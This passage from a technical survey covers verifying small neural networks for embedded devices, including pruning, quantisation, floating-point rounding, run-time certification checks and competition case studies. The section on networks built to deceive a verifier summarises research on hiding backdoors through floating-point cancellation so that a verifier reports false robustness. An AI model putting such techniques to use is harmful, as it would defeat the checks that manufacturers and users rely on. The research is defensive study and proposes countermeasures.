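The CNN5 results are the best evidence among these experiments that a smaller network can compete under current training methods. However, Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they trained each configuration only once. They also warn that the 300-second limit may favour smaller networks, because a wide network has more to gain from extra time. The wide CNN-7's many timeouts in the verification competition are consistent with this.

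Verification time did not fall in proportion to network size. CNN5 has about a fifth as many hidden neurons as the wide CNN-7, but its verification time was 33% lower with MTL-IBP and about 50% lower with SABR. With MTL-IBP, the narrow CNN-7 took longer than the wide one. These times are averages over several networks with different settings, and a network whose training gave little weight to the interval bound is harder to verify at any size. The time limit also hides some of the difference, because an image that would need an hour counts as 300 seconds.

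### Removing weights from a trained network

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero, or by removing whole neurons. It can also make the network easier to certify. Take the two-neuron example again, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

IBP gives a lower bound of −1.5 for this margin. If we set both weights on x₂ to zero, the margin becomes 2.5 − 2ReLU(x₁). IBP then gives each neuron the range [−1, 1] and the margin a lower bound of 0.5, which is its true minimum. The input is certified because this bound is positive.

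The pruned network is easier to certify because its output doesn't depend on x₂, so an attacker can't change the classification by altering x₂. Pruning loses nothing if x₂ carries no useful information, but if some class depends on x₂, the network can no longer recognise that class.

In a deeper network, the effect on the bounds is less predictable. If the earlier ranges stay the same, setting one of a neuron's weights to zero narrows the range that IBP computes for the neuron's input. But it also moves the centre of that range, so a neuron that was inactive throughout the box may become unstable, which widens the ranges of later neurons.

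Pruning weights saves memory only if the device stores them in a compressed form or if pruning removes whole channels. Zeroing scattered weights doesn't reduce the number of ReLUs, but it may make more of them stable, which could explain why the sparse networks of Xiao and colleagues were easier to verify.

Faster proofs do not show that pruning beats training a small network from scratch. To test that, a developer would have to compare the two methods at the same final size and radius, with the same verifier, and count the computation spent on the large network before pruning. It is not enough for more inputs to be certified for the pruned network than for the original large one, because a small network trained with a well-tuned schedule might do better still.

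### Below one million parameters

None of the size comparisons above includes a network with fewer than one million parameters trained with SABR, MTL-IBP or a later method. The closest evidence for microcontroller-sized networks comes from the small MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the small and medium models of 2018, and the CORA and safeNLP networks in the verification competition.

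On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the best CNN-7 result in the previous section was 98.53%. A network with fewer than 900,000 parameters, trained with a method from 2018, came within 1.6 points of that. The loss due to size is therefore no larger than this gap, and a small network is enough for handwritten digits at this radius.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is much harder to estimate. At 2/255, current methods certify about 65% of the images with CNN-7, 15 points more than with the older small or medium model. But much of that gain came from better training. In 2018, IBP certified 50.02% even with the large model available, and CNN-7 trained with IBP now certifies 55.99%. The newer methods would probably raise the small model's certified accuracy too, but we can't tell by how much. The estimate for the MLPerf Tiny image classifier is even less certain, because it has fewer than 100,000 parameters, less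 than a quarter as many as the small model.

Small networks are easier to verify, which could offset some of their lost capacity. An exact verifier should still work with looser bounds on a small network, so the developer could reduce the interval bound's weight in training further before certified accuracy falls. None of these experiments measures this plausible advantage.

These networks may also be easier to shrink than they look from their parameter counts. As in CNN-7, about 97% of CNN5's parameters are in the first dense layer, and CNN5's three convolutions have only 112,576. If we removed the hidden dense layer, averaged each of the last 128 channels over the image and connected the averages directly to the ten classes, the new output layer would have 1,290 parameters. The total would be 113,866, or about 114 KB at one byte each, which is close to the 96 KB of the MLPerf Tiny classifier.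 The same change would reduce CNN-7 to about 409 KB.

Such a design may suit interval bounds, because the interval of an average is no wider than the widest interval among the values averaged. By the formula of Shi and colleagues, the dense layer in CNN5, with 8,192 inputs per neuron, would widen intervals by a factor of about 23 under standard starting weights. However, averaging discards the position of each feature, and the smaller network loses 512 hidden neurons. The chip also needs working memory for the outputs of each layer, and the first layer of CNN5 alone produces 65,536 values.

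Distillation from a larger teacher might also help a network of this size, but the AD-CERT and CC-DIST experiments don't test this. A developer could measure the loss from shrinking the network directly by training several sizes with the same method, tuning each separately and verifying them all exactly on the full test set. Tuning CNN5 with plain IBP took Kaulen and colleagues 63 hours on one graphics card, so the same search on a network of 114,000 parameters should be practical for a manufacturer.

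## Tests of the deployed program: rounding, quantisation and checks at run time

The proofs in the previous sections treat a network as a function on real numbers. A device computes with floating-point numbers or small integers and rounds after almost every step, so the program on the chip is a slightly different function. If the smallest margin is close to zero, rounding can break a property that holds for the original network.

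The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how this happens. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At a radius of 1.22, the smallest margin is 2.5 − 2 × 1.22 = 0.06, so the network is robust. Now suppose a chip has only three bits for the constant and for each ReLU output, which gives it the eight levels 0, 0.4, 0.8, …, 2.8. At the input (1.22, 0.2) it computes:

| | Real numbers | Nearest level on the chip |
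|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Margin | 0.06 | −0.4 |

The chip misclassifies this input, although the proof for the real-valued network is correct. Each of the three roundings can reduce the margin by at most half a step, so together they can reduce it by up to 1.5 steps, or 0.6. With eight bits over the same range, a step is about 0.011 and the total reduction is at most 0.017, so the margin of 0.06 stays positive.

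The same argument works for any network. If the smallest real-valued margin is larger than the most that rounding can reduce it, the deployed program is robust too. Bounding the effect of rounding for every input in the box is difficult because later layers can magnify errors from earlier ones.

### Floating-point errors on verified networks

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Two programs that run the same network can therefore give slightly different scores.

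Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such differences can break a certificate. They trained one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, both with the LeNet-style layers described earlier, and verified them with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They took 32 certified test images per data set and ran each network with five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics cards, which gave 320 combinations of image and implementation. In 82 of these, they found an image within the permitted radius that the network classified differently from the original, although the verifier had ruled this out.

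CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of the failures and MNIST for 16. The number of failures also depended on the implementation. Winograd convolution, which uses fewer multiplications but has larger rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases.

However, Jia and Rinard had changed the brightness of each test image until the verifier's claim only just held. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the altered ones, because its looser bounds need a larger margin. The experiment shows that the certificates can be false, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on unaltered images.

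More recent evidence suggests that such failures are rare in honestly trained networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for them in three 32-bit classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The certificates came from a verifier that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. When Murray could choose both the image and the radius, he found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none for certified test images at the usual radii. This doesn't prove that none exist, but it is consistent with most margins being far larger than the rounding errors of a 32-bit program.

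Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, as a safety margin, guarantees nothing unless someone also bounds the rounding error. For some networks, the gap between the claimed radius and the true one could be much wider than expected.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Rounding is a much bigger problem if the developer doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights. In double precision, the 64-bit format that many verifiers use, a computer working from left to right calculates 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ as 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 2020. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this effect to hide a backdoor, a change that lets an attacker trigger wrong answers on demand.

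"Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" added a backdoor to the small MNIST network that MIPVerify had found to be robust on 95.62% of the test digits. A small change to a single pixel then switched the prediction to another class. The change was within the permitted radius for every test image, so the true robust accuracy was 0%. MIPVerify still reported 95.62%, because its solver rounded away the part of the calculation that activated the backdoor.

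Zombori and colleagues also propose a defence that adds a tiny amount of random noise to every weight before verification. This hardly changes an ordinary network. With noise of one part in a billion, the original network kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and the verifier reached the same result on every test image. In the modified network, the noise disrupts the exact cancellation the backdoor depends on, which permanently disables the backdoor in about half of all cases. In one case where it still worked, the verifier detected the problem on 98.3% of the test images. A manufacturer should ship the noisy network that it verified, so that the certificate applies to the weights on the device. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

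Murray found that a cautious verifier can also be wrong. His modified networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the real-valued certificates stayed almost the same. On MNIST, 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a nearby image that the program classified differently. The same was true of 204 certified images (2.5%) on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed some.

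Murray also describes backdoors that activate only in a particular computing environment, such as one that sums in a different order or uses lower precision. A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still miss such a backdoor if it analyses the full-precision network but the device runs a different version. A manufacturer that trains its own network has little reason to fear these attacks, but one that downloads or buys a network should verify the exact program it ships.

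### Wrong answers from the verifiers

Verifiers usually round their own calculations. According to Jia and Rinard, both Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally produced wrong results on large benchmarks.

The organisers of the verification competition changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes what is being verified, because a robust network may have a counterexample just outside the box. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right under the rules.

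Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks. If the output meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof has given a wrong answer. If the output misses the conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases can still depend on numerical details of ONNX Runtime.

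The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If none does, the false proof earns the same ten points as a correct one. A high score is therefore good evidence that a tool is reliable, but it does not establish that every proof is correct.

Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. In its own calculations, PyRAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them.

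Accounting for the network's rounding as well can greatly reduce certified accuracy. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier based on DeepPoly, and deliberately counted only part of the rounding in a 32-bit network. Certified accuracy fell from 97.09% to 96.73% on MNIST and from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to every product it computes, and these allowances build up over many wide layers. With 64-bit arithmetic, the loss disappeared.

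Another approach is to translate the network into C code and apply a general program verifier. This brings the proof closest to what the device runs, but it doesn't yet scale well. Murray cites a benchmark of such programs on which verifiers solved few of the problems. The programs have up to 170,000 parameters, about the size of a microcontroller network.

### Integer networks

Most microcontroller networks use 8-bit integers, which avoid some of these problems. Integer addition is exact, so its order makes no difference as long as no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard recommend quantisation for this reason. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the error in the computed sum is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. Every correct implementation then gives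 the same answer, and a verifier can model the computation exactly.

The quantised network still needs its own proof. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a neuron in such a network in three steps:

1. Multiply the integer inputs by integer weights, add them up and add the bias.
2. Divide the sum by 2ᵏ and round down, which a chip does by dropping the last k bits.
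3. Replace negative results by 0 and results above 2ᴺ − 1 by 2ᴺ − 1.

They cite earlier research that found networks whose properties held at one precision and failed at another, including some that developers use in practice.

Interval bounds work well for these neurons. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and a bias of 4, and its inputs lie in [10, 14] and [5, 9]. The smallest sum is 30 − 18 + 4 = 16 and the largest is 42 − 10 + 4 = 36. If the chip then drops the last three bits, which divides the sum by 8 and rounds down, the output lies in [2, 4]. Steps 2 and 3 never reverse the order of two numbers, so the verifier only needs to apply them to both ends of the range, as it does with a ReLU. It can use the same integer operations as the chip, so the bound needs no extra allowance for rounding.

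A developer can also train on this bound. The only obstacle is that the rounded output is a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training for low precision usually avoids this problem by rounding in the forward pass but calculating gradients as if the rounding step weren't there. The resulting certificate applies to the integer program itself. The certified accuracies in the earlier sections come from floating-point networks, so they don't measure any accuracy lost by this method.

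The precision of the input also matters. With 8-bit images, a radius of 2/255 lets an attacker move each value up or down by at most two levels. Suppose the chip keeps only the top four bits of each value, so that every group of 16 levels becomes one. The attacker then can't change about three quarters of the possible values, because they are too far from the edge of their group. The other quarter can be moved to the next group, which is like a change of 16 levels, eight times the original radius.

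Quantisation makes exact verification harder. A ReLU has two linear pieces, while an 8-bit neuron can have 256 constant ones, so the linear programs behind many exact verifiers become very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the property can be any bitwise formula about the outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most experts believe it is larger than NP.

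This theorem has little bearing on 8-bit chips, because its proof needs neurons with an exponentially large number of bits. If every number has eight bits, a counterexample is short and takes one run of the network to check, so the search for a counterexample is in NP, as it is for real-valued networks. The search is still NP-hard, by the same kind of 3-SAT argument. In practice, the difficulty comes mostly from the number of pieces per neuron.

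Henzinger and colleagues encode the network as a logical formula over individual bits and give it to an SMT solver. They made this faster in three ways, after first computing a range for each value:

- If the range determines a value in advance, they replace it with a constant. A neuron whose sum is always negative outputs 0, for example.
- They give each variable only as many bits as it needs. A value between 0 and 37 takes six bits, even if the chip has a 32-bit register for it.
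- They remove parts of the formula that repeat the same calculation on bits.

Together, these changes made verification up to a thousand times faster than with existing tools. Certified training should also help, because it narrows the ranges, so that more values are fixed in advance and the others need fewer bits.

The most extreme form of quantisation is a binarised network, which uses only the values 1 and −1. A neuron with five inputs and no bias outputs 1 if at least three inputs have the same sign as their weights, and −1 otherwise. A solver for logical formulas can handle this counting condition directly. Jia and Rinard, who also developed an exact verifier for binarised networks, point out that verifying them is both sound and complete, with no floating-point error. Henzinger and colleagues note that solvers can handle binarised networks of decent size but that few applications use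 such networks, although researchers have verified some for traffic signs.

### Reusing a proof after compression

A developer may quantise, prune or retrain a network several times before release. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that verifies each new version by starting from the previous proof.

In the two-neuron example, branch and bound computed five bounds, but the proof consists only of the bounds for the three final cases. If quantisation then changes the weights slightly, these cases still cover every input, because each neuron must have one sign or the other whatever its weights are. The verifier can therefore start with these three cases and skip the two bounds that failed last time. If one of the cases now fails, the verifier splits it further.

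IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bound and moves the most effective ones to the top. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, an ordinary verifier computes nine bounds, simple reuse computes five and IVAN computes three. They proved that for small enough weight changes, the old and new proofs have the same cases. In their experiments, compared with a verifier that starts from scratch, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The largest speed-up was 43-fold.

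Incremental verification saves no work when a single linear bound proves robustness, because there are no splits to reuse. One bound is often enough for a small network with certified training, and verifying such a network again is quick anyway. The method helps most with networks that are harder to verify.

It also has two limitations for embedded devices. The new network needs the same ReLUs as the old one, so a developer who removes whole channels can't reuse the proof directly. Ugare and colleagues also treat quantisation as a small change to the weights, so a proof that a network with 8-bit weights is robust doesn't cover the rounding of its activations on the chip.

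A related approach, differential verification, bounds how much the outputs of two versions of a network can differ within the box. If the original network's smallest margin is 0.5 and quantisation can change the margin by at most 0.2, the quantised network's margin is at least 0.3. According to Murray, existing methods of this kind also assume that both versions compute with real numbers.

### What a check at run time would prove

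Certified accuracy describes a test set, so a device that needs a guarantee for the next photograph has to check that photograph itself.

The device has only the image x′ that reaches it, not the original x. Suppose the attacker has changed each value of x by at most ε. Then x lies in the box of radius ε around x′. If the check proves that the network gives the same answer throughout this box, the network also gives that answer for x, so the attacker has not changed the answer.

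A certified answer may still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original input too. For one of Murray's networks, trained on a particle-physics data set called HIGGS, his check certified 76.76% of the test inputs. Only 59.13% were both certified and correctly classified, so nearly a quarter of the certified answers were wrong.

An attacker can also try to make the check fail, so that the device refuses to answer. This is impossible if the check would succeed on the original image with a radius of 2ε, because the box around x′ lies inside that larger box, and the interval and Lipschitz checks below also succeed on any smaller box inside one where they succeed. A device that should keep working under attacks of 2/255 therefore needs a network that it can certify at 4/255, and the larger radius lowers accuracy. Otherwise the designer has to decide what happens after a failed check.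 A doorbell could take another picture, but a machine that must react immediately may have no good alternative.

### An interval pass on the device

The simplest check is to run IBP on every input. Together with the prediction, this is about three times the device's normal work.

Memory may be a tighter limit. The device has to store a lower and an upper bound for every activation instead of one value. The first layer of the CNN5 described in the previous section has 65,536 outputs, which take 66 KB at one byte each, and the bounds would take 131 KB. The device doesn't need a second copy of the weights, because it can take their absolute values as it reads them.

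The bigger restriction is on training. A device can't run branch and bound on every image, so it can certify only the images that IBP certifies by itself, which may be few for a network trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. A developer who wants this check should choose the training settings by the share of images that IBP can certify, even if other settings give a higher certified accuracy under exact verification.

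### A margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

A cheaper check uses a limit on how quickly the margin can change. A number Lⱼ is a Lipschitz constant for the margin against class j if, for any two inputs x and y,

|mⱼ(x) − mⱼ(y)| ≤ Lⱼ × (distance between x and y)

If an attacker can move the input by a distance of at most ε, the margin falls by at most Lⱼε. The answer is therefore robust if

mⱼ(x) > Lⱼε for every rival class j

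or, equivalently, if the smallest value of mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ is greater than ε. The developer computes the constants once, before shipping. The device then only compares the scores that it has already calculated.

Murray measures distance with the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. We can get a Lipschitz constant L for a network by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector and multiplying these factors together. A ReLU never stretches distances. In the two-neuron example, the first layer stretches by at most √2, and so does the final step that subtracts both ReLUs, so L = 2. At (0, 0), the margin is 2.5 and the certified radius is 1.25, which is the true radius. At (−1, 0), the margin is also 2.5, so the check again gives 1.25, but the true radius is 2.25. L has to cover the steepest part of the function, so the check underestimates robustness wherever the function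 is flatter.

An ℓ2 certificate is also much weaker than an ℓ∞ certificate of the same radius. Murray's radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.141, and the largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside this ball has a radius of 0.65/255. To cover the usual ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255, the ball would need a radius of 0.43. SortNet, the distance-based network described earlier, avoids this mismatch because its Lipschitz constants are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

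### The correction for floating-point arithmetic

A floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump when the input barely changes. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-valued network and subtracts two allowances for rounding:

(computed margin at x) − Lⱼε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ is the most that rounding can change the margin at x, and E₂ is the most it can change the margin at any input within distance ε of x. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the real margin between x and another input, so relating the computed margins requires allowing for rounding at both inputs.

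The allowances build up layer by layer. If D is a bound on the error that enters a layer, the bound on the error that leaves it is

αD + β

where α is slightly more than the layer's stretching factor and β is the new rounding error. This new error grows with the number of inputs per neuron and with the size of the values. Murray also checks that no intermediate result becomes too large for the number format.

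He tested the check on six fully connected networks, five of which are shown in the table. The radius is an ℓ2 distance, and certified accuracy is defined as usual but with this norm. The last column gives the time per input on a laptop processor.

| Data set | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit | Certified, 32-bit with measurements | Time, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
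| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 1.95 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.82 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.68 ms |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91% | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4.06 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.52 ms |

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, rounding reduced certified accuracy by about one point or less. On CIFAR-10, it reduced certified accuracy by more than half. The network's size can't explain this, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only 0.8 points. Murray attributes the loss to the data. A CIFAR-10 image has many more values than an EMNIST character, so its length as a vector is greater, and the allowance for rounding grows with that length. Its certified radius is also smaller, so less change is permitted.

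The version with measurements also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic on the same input and uses the result to tighten the allowances. This is better suited to testing before release than to use on a small device, where the 64-bit run would add a second, slower prediction.

The check should need little computation or memory beyond the prediction itself, though this has not been measured. The device would compute the length of the input vector, do a few multiplications per layer and compare the result with each margin. With ten classes, the constants for all 45 pairs take less than a kilobyte. Computing the stretching factors took Murray between 5.5 seconds and about three minutes per network, but this is done only once, on the developer's computer. His smallest network has 216,000 parameters, or 0.86 MB as 32-bit numbers, which would fit on the MLPerf Tiny board. The first layer of the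 CIFAR-10 network alone would take more than 6 MB.

Murray checked his theorems in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The certifier is a separate Python program that has not been verified this way. A version for a microcontroller would also have to round its own calculations in the safe direction.

With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the method's allowances became so large that the check certified nothing. The method also doesn't cover integer arithmetic, so a typical 8-bit microcontroller network would need new error bounds, and 8-bit rounding is much coarser than 32-bit floating-point rounding. The interval pass seems better for such a network because it can follow the integer arithmetic exactly. Both checks suit small devices better than randomised smoothing, which needs many forward passes per answer.

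## Case studies of small networks verified for real uses

Researchers have tried verifiers on small networks for aircraft, traffic signs and medical signals. In the 2026 verification competition, the best tools solved every verification problem for two sets of aircraft networks. No tool proved robustness for any image on traffic-sign classifiers small enough for a microcontroller.

### Collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

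The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft how to turn when another one comes near. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, passes them through 300 ReLUs in six layers, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give an example of a property such a network should have. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rank a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option. This differs from image robustness, where the true class must rank above every other class. A strong left turn needs only one other advisory ranked below it, and this can be a different advisory in different parts of the input region.

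An ACAS Xu property also covers a whole region of flight situations that engineers define in advance, rather than a small box around one example. Once a verifier has proved the property, the device doesn't need to check it again for any situation in that region.

The benchmark has ten properties. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 problems. When researchers first attempted them, verification took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

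The numbered list of results falls into blocks that match the order of the properties:

| Property | Networks | Proved | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | one each | 4 | 2 |

Property 2 accounts for most of the failures. Properties 3 and 4 fail on the same three networks, the seventh to ninth in the list. Researchers later extended the first four properties to all 45 networks, so some failures may involve networks that the property was not originally meant to cover.

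α,β-CROWN found each counterexample in about half a second or less. Proofs took longer, and one of the hardest was for property 2, which took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and Vibecheck 18.1. Several other tools ran out of time on it. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem into cases, found only 54 of the 139 proofs, so these networks still need an exact verifier despite their size.

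Even a complete set of proofs would not establish that two aircraft never collide. Each proof covers one answer from one network, but a flight involves a long series of advisories, and the pilot or autopilot has to follow them. The proofs also assume that the five measurements are correct, so a verified network may still give the wrong advice if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

The competition's extended track included a newer ACAS Xu benchmark with "monotonic" in its name, which usually means that an output must move in only one direction as an input rises. α,β-CROWN and three other tools found counterexamples for all 50 problems, showing that these networks, though easy to verify, did not behave as required.

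### Remaining life of aircraft parts

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed three convolutional networks that estimate how long a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, about the size of the MLPerf Tiny models, and read 400 to 800 values from sensors over a period of time. The output is a number instead of a class, and Collins proposed three kinds of property:

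- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. More signs of wear, for example, shouldn't lengthen a part's predicted life.
- If-then rules: when certain inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range too.

The 2026 competition included 62 such problems, with an average time limit of just under six minutes. Seven tools solved them all, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17. An eighth, CORA, found all 45 proofs but none of the counterexamples.

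The 17 counterexamples may not reveal faults that matter in service. A script picks the starting points for the first two kinds of property at random from test data, and the permitted changes go up to 40%. A failure at 40% may only mean the requirement was too strict, and an engineer would have to decide how large a sensor error the part could really produce.

The robustness problems are also narrower than the usual ones for images, because at most 16 of the 400 or more input values can change (no more than 4%).

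Aviation authorities have to approve such networks before an aircraft can use them for safety-critical functions. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Collins cites the report in the benchmark's description and argues that assessing a trained model's correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing that it has no unintended functions. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to seek proofs even if it isn't concerned about attackers.

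### Binarised networks for traffic signs

Binarised networks, whose weights are almost all 1 or −1, suit small devices because each binary weight takes one bit. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara trained three of them to recognise 43 kinds of German road sign, and tested two of the three on Belgian and Chinese signs as well. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe the networks in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. The memory column below counts one bit for each binary weight and four bytes for each other weight.

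| Input image | Parameters | Memory | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 231 KB | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 116 KB | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 126 KB | 81.54% | – | – |

All three networks would fit on the MLPerf Tiny board, although the largest has more than four times as many parameters as the CNN5 from the first section.

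The benchmark tests three images per network at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in pixel levels out of 255), for a total of 45 problems with a limit of 480 seconds each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one, but no tool found a proof for any of them.

The best tool therefore left nine problems unsolved. A counterexample at one radius is also valid at every larger radius, so the unsolved problems are probably at the smaller radii, where the network may or may not be robust.

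These results reflect the networks more than the verifiers. Eraşcu and Postovan mention 30 passes through the training data but no adversarial or certified training, and no verifier can prove a property that is false. A more specialised tool might also settle some of the open problems. For example, Jia and Rinard's exact verifier for binarised networks did not take part.

The largest network also loses 15 percentage points of accuracy when it is tested on Chinese instead of German signs, even without an attack.

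### Seizure and arrhythmia detectors

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, made small medical classifiers easier to verify by removing weights after training. They trained a separate network for each patient:

| | Epileptic seizures | Irregular heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 23 | 14 |
| Inputs | 2,048 | 320 |
| Convolutional layers | 2 | 1 |
| Neurons in the dense layer | 40 | 40 |
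| Largest radius tested | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy before | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy after | 82.5% | 92.0% |

The seizure networks read brain signals from two pairs of electrodes, and the heartbeat networks read an electrocardiogram. If the convolution in a heartbeat network moves one value at a time, the layer sizes imply 31,000 to 39,000 parameters, at most about as many as the MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter has.

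The method works through the network one layer at a time, solving a linear program that minimizes the total size of the layer's weights and sets many of them to zero. On a set of validation recordings, each neuron must stay within a chosen tolerance of its old value and on the same side of zero, and the network must still choose the correct class.

Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal and positive in every validation recording. Replacing the expression with x₁ gives the same values on those recordings and reduces the sum of the absolute weights from 5 to 1. If each input can change by up to δ, the old neuron's output can change by up to 5δ, and the new one's by only δ. The replacement makes the network easier to verify and more robust. But if x₁ and x₂ differ in a new recording, the old and new neurons give different values, and the new network may misclassify the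 recording.

The small number of validation samples probably explains the lower accuracy of the seizure detectors. Patients had 252 samples on average, and a fifth of these were used for validation, so about 50 samples had to represent everything the network should preserve. One patient had only 44 samples in total. Accuracy did not fall on the heartbeat data, which had about 120 validation samples per patient. The "hard guarantees" in the paper's subtitle apply only to these validation samples, not to new recordings.

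Baninajjar and colleagues verified the networks with two incomplete verifiers, ERAN and SafeDeep. After the change, these proved robustness for up to 24 times as many seizure samples and up to 34 times as many heartbeat samples. A 34-fold gain could still leave many heartbeats without a proof, because such ratios are largest where the original network had almost no proofs. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the largest gain was 76-fold, for a network on which ERAN certified one of 200 test images before the change and 76 after it, at a radius of 0.03. At a radius of 0.01, the share of images certified for the same network rose from 75.5% to 92%.

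Deleting the smallest weights worked less well. When Baninajjar and colleagues pruned the seizure networks this way to about the same sparsity as their own method achieved, accuracy dropped to 68.4%.

For a medical device, accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is acceptable. A missed seizure and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so a three-point drop could come mostly from either.

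### Do few inputs explain the successes?

The aircraft networks have few inputs that can change, and tools settled every problem about them. The traffic-sign networks have thousands, and tools proved nothing. Four other benchmarks from the 2026 competition help to test whether this pattern holds:

- An aircraft taxiing controller normally steers by camera images. For verification, researchers put an image generator in front of it, so that the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. The output has to stay close to that of a simple linear model.
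- A drone controller has to bring the drone back to a stable state from anywhere in a given region.
- A set of indoor object classifiers has to give the same answer when a robot's camera moves or turns slightly.
- A set of malware classifiers has about 4,000 inputs.

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN. For the aircraft parts, the number of changing inputs refers to the robustness properties.

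| Use | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,305 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 2 to 16 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
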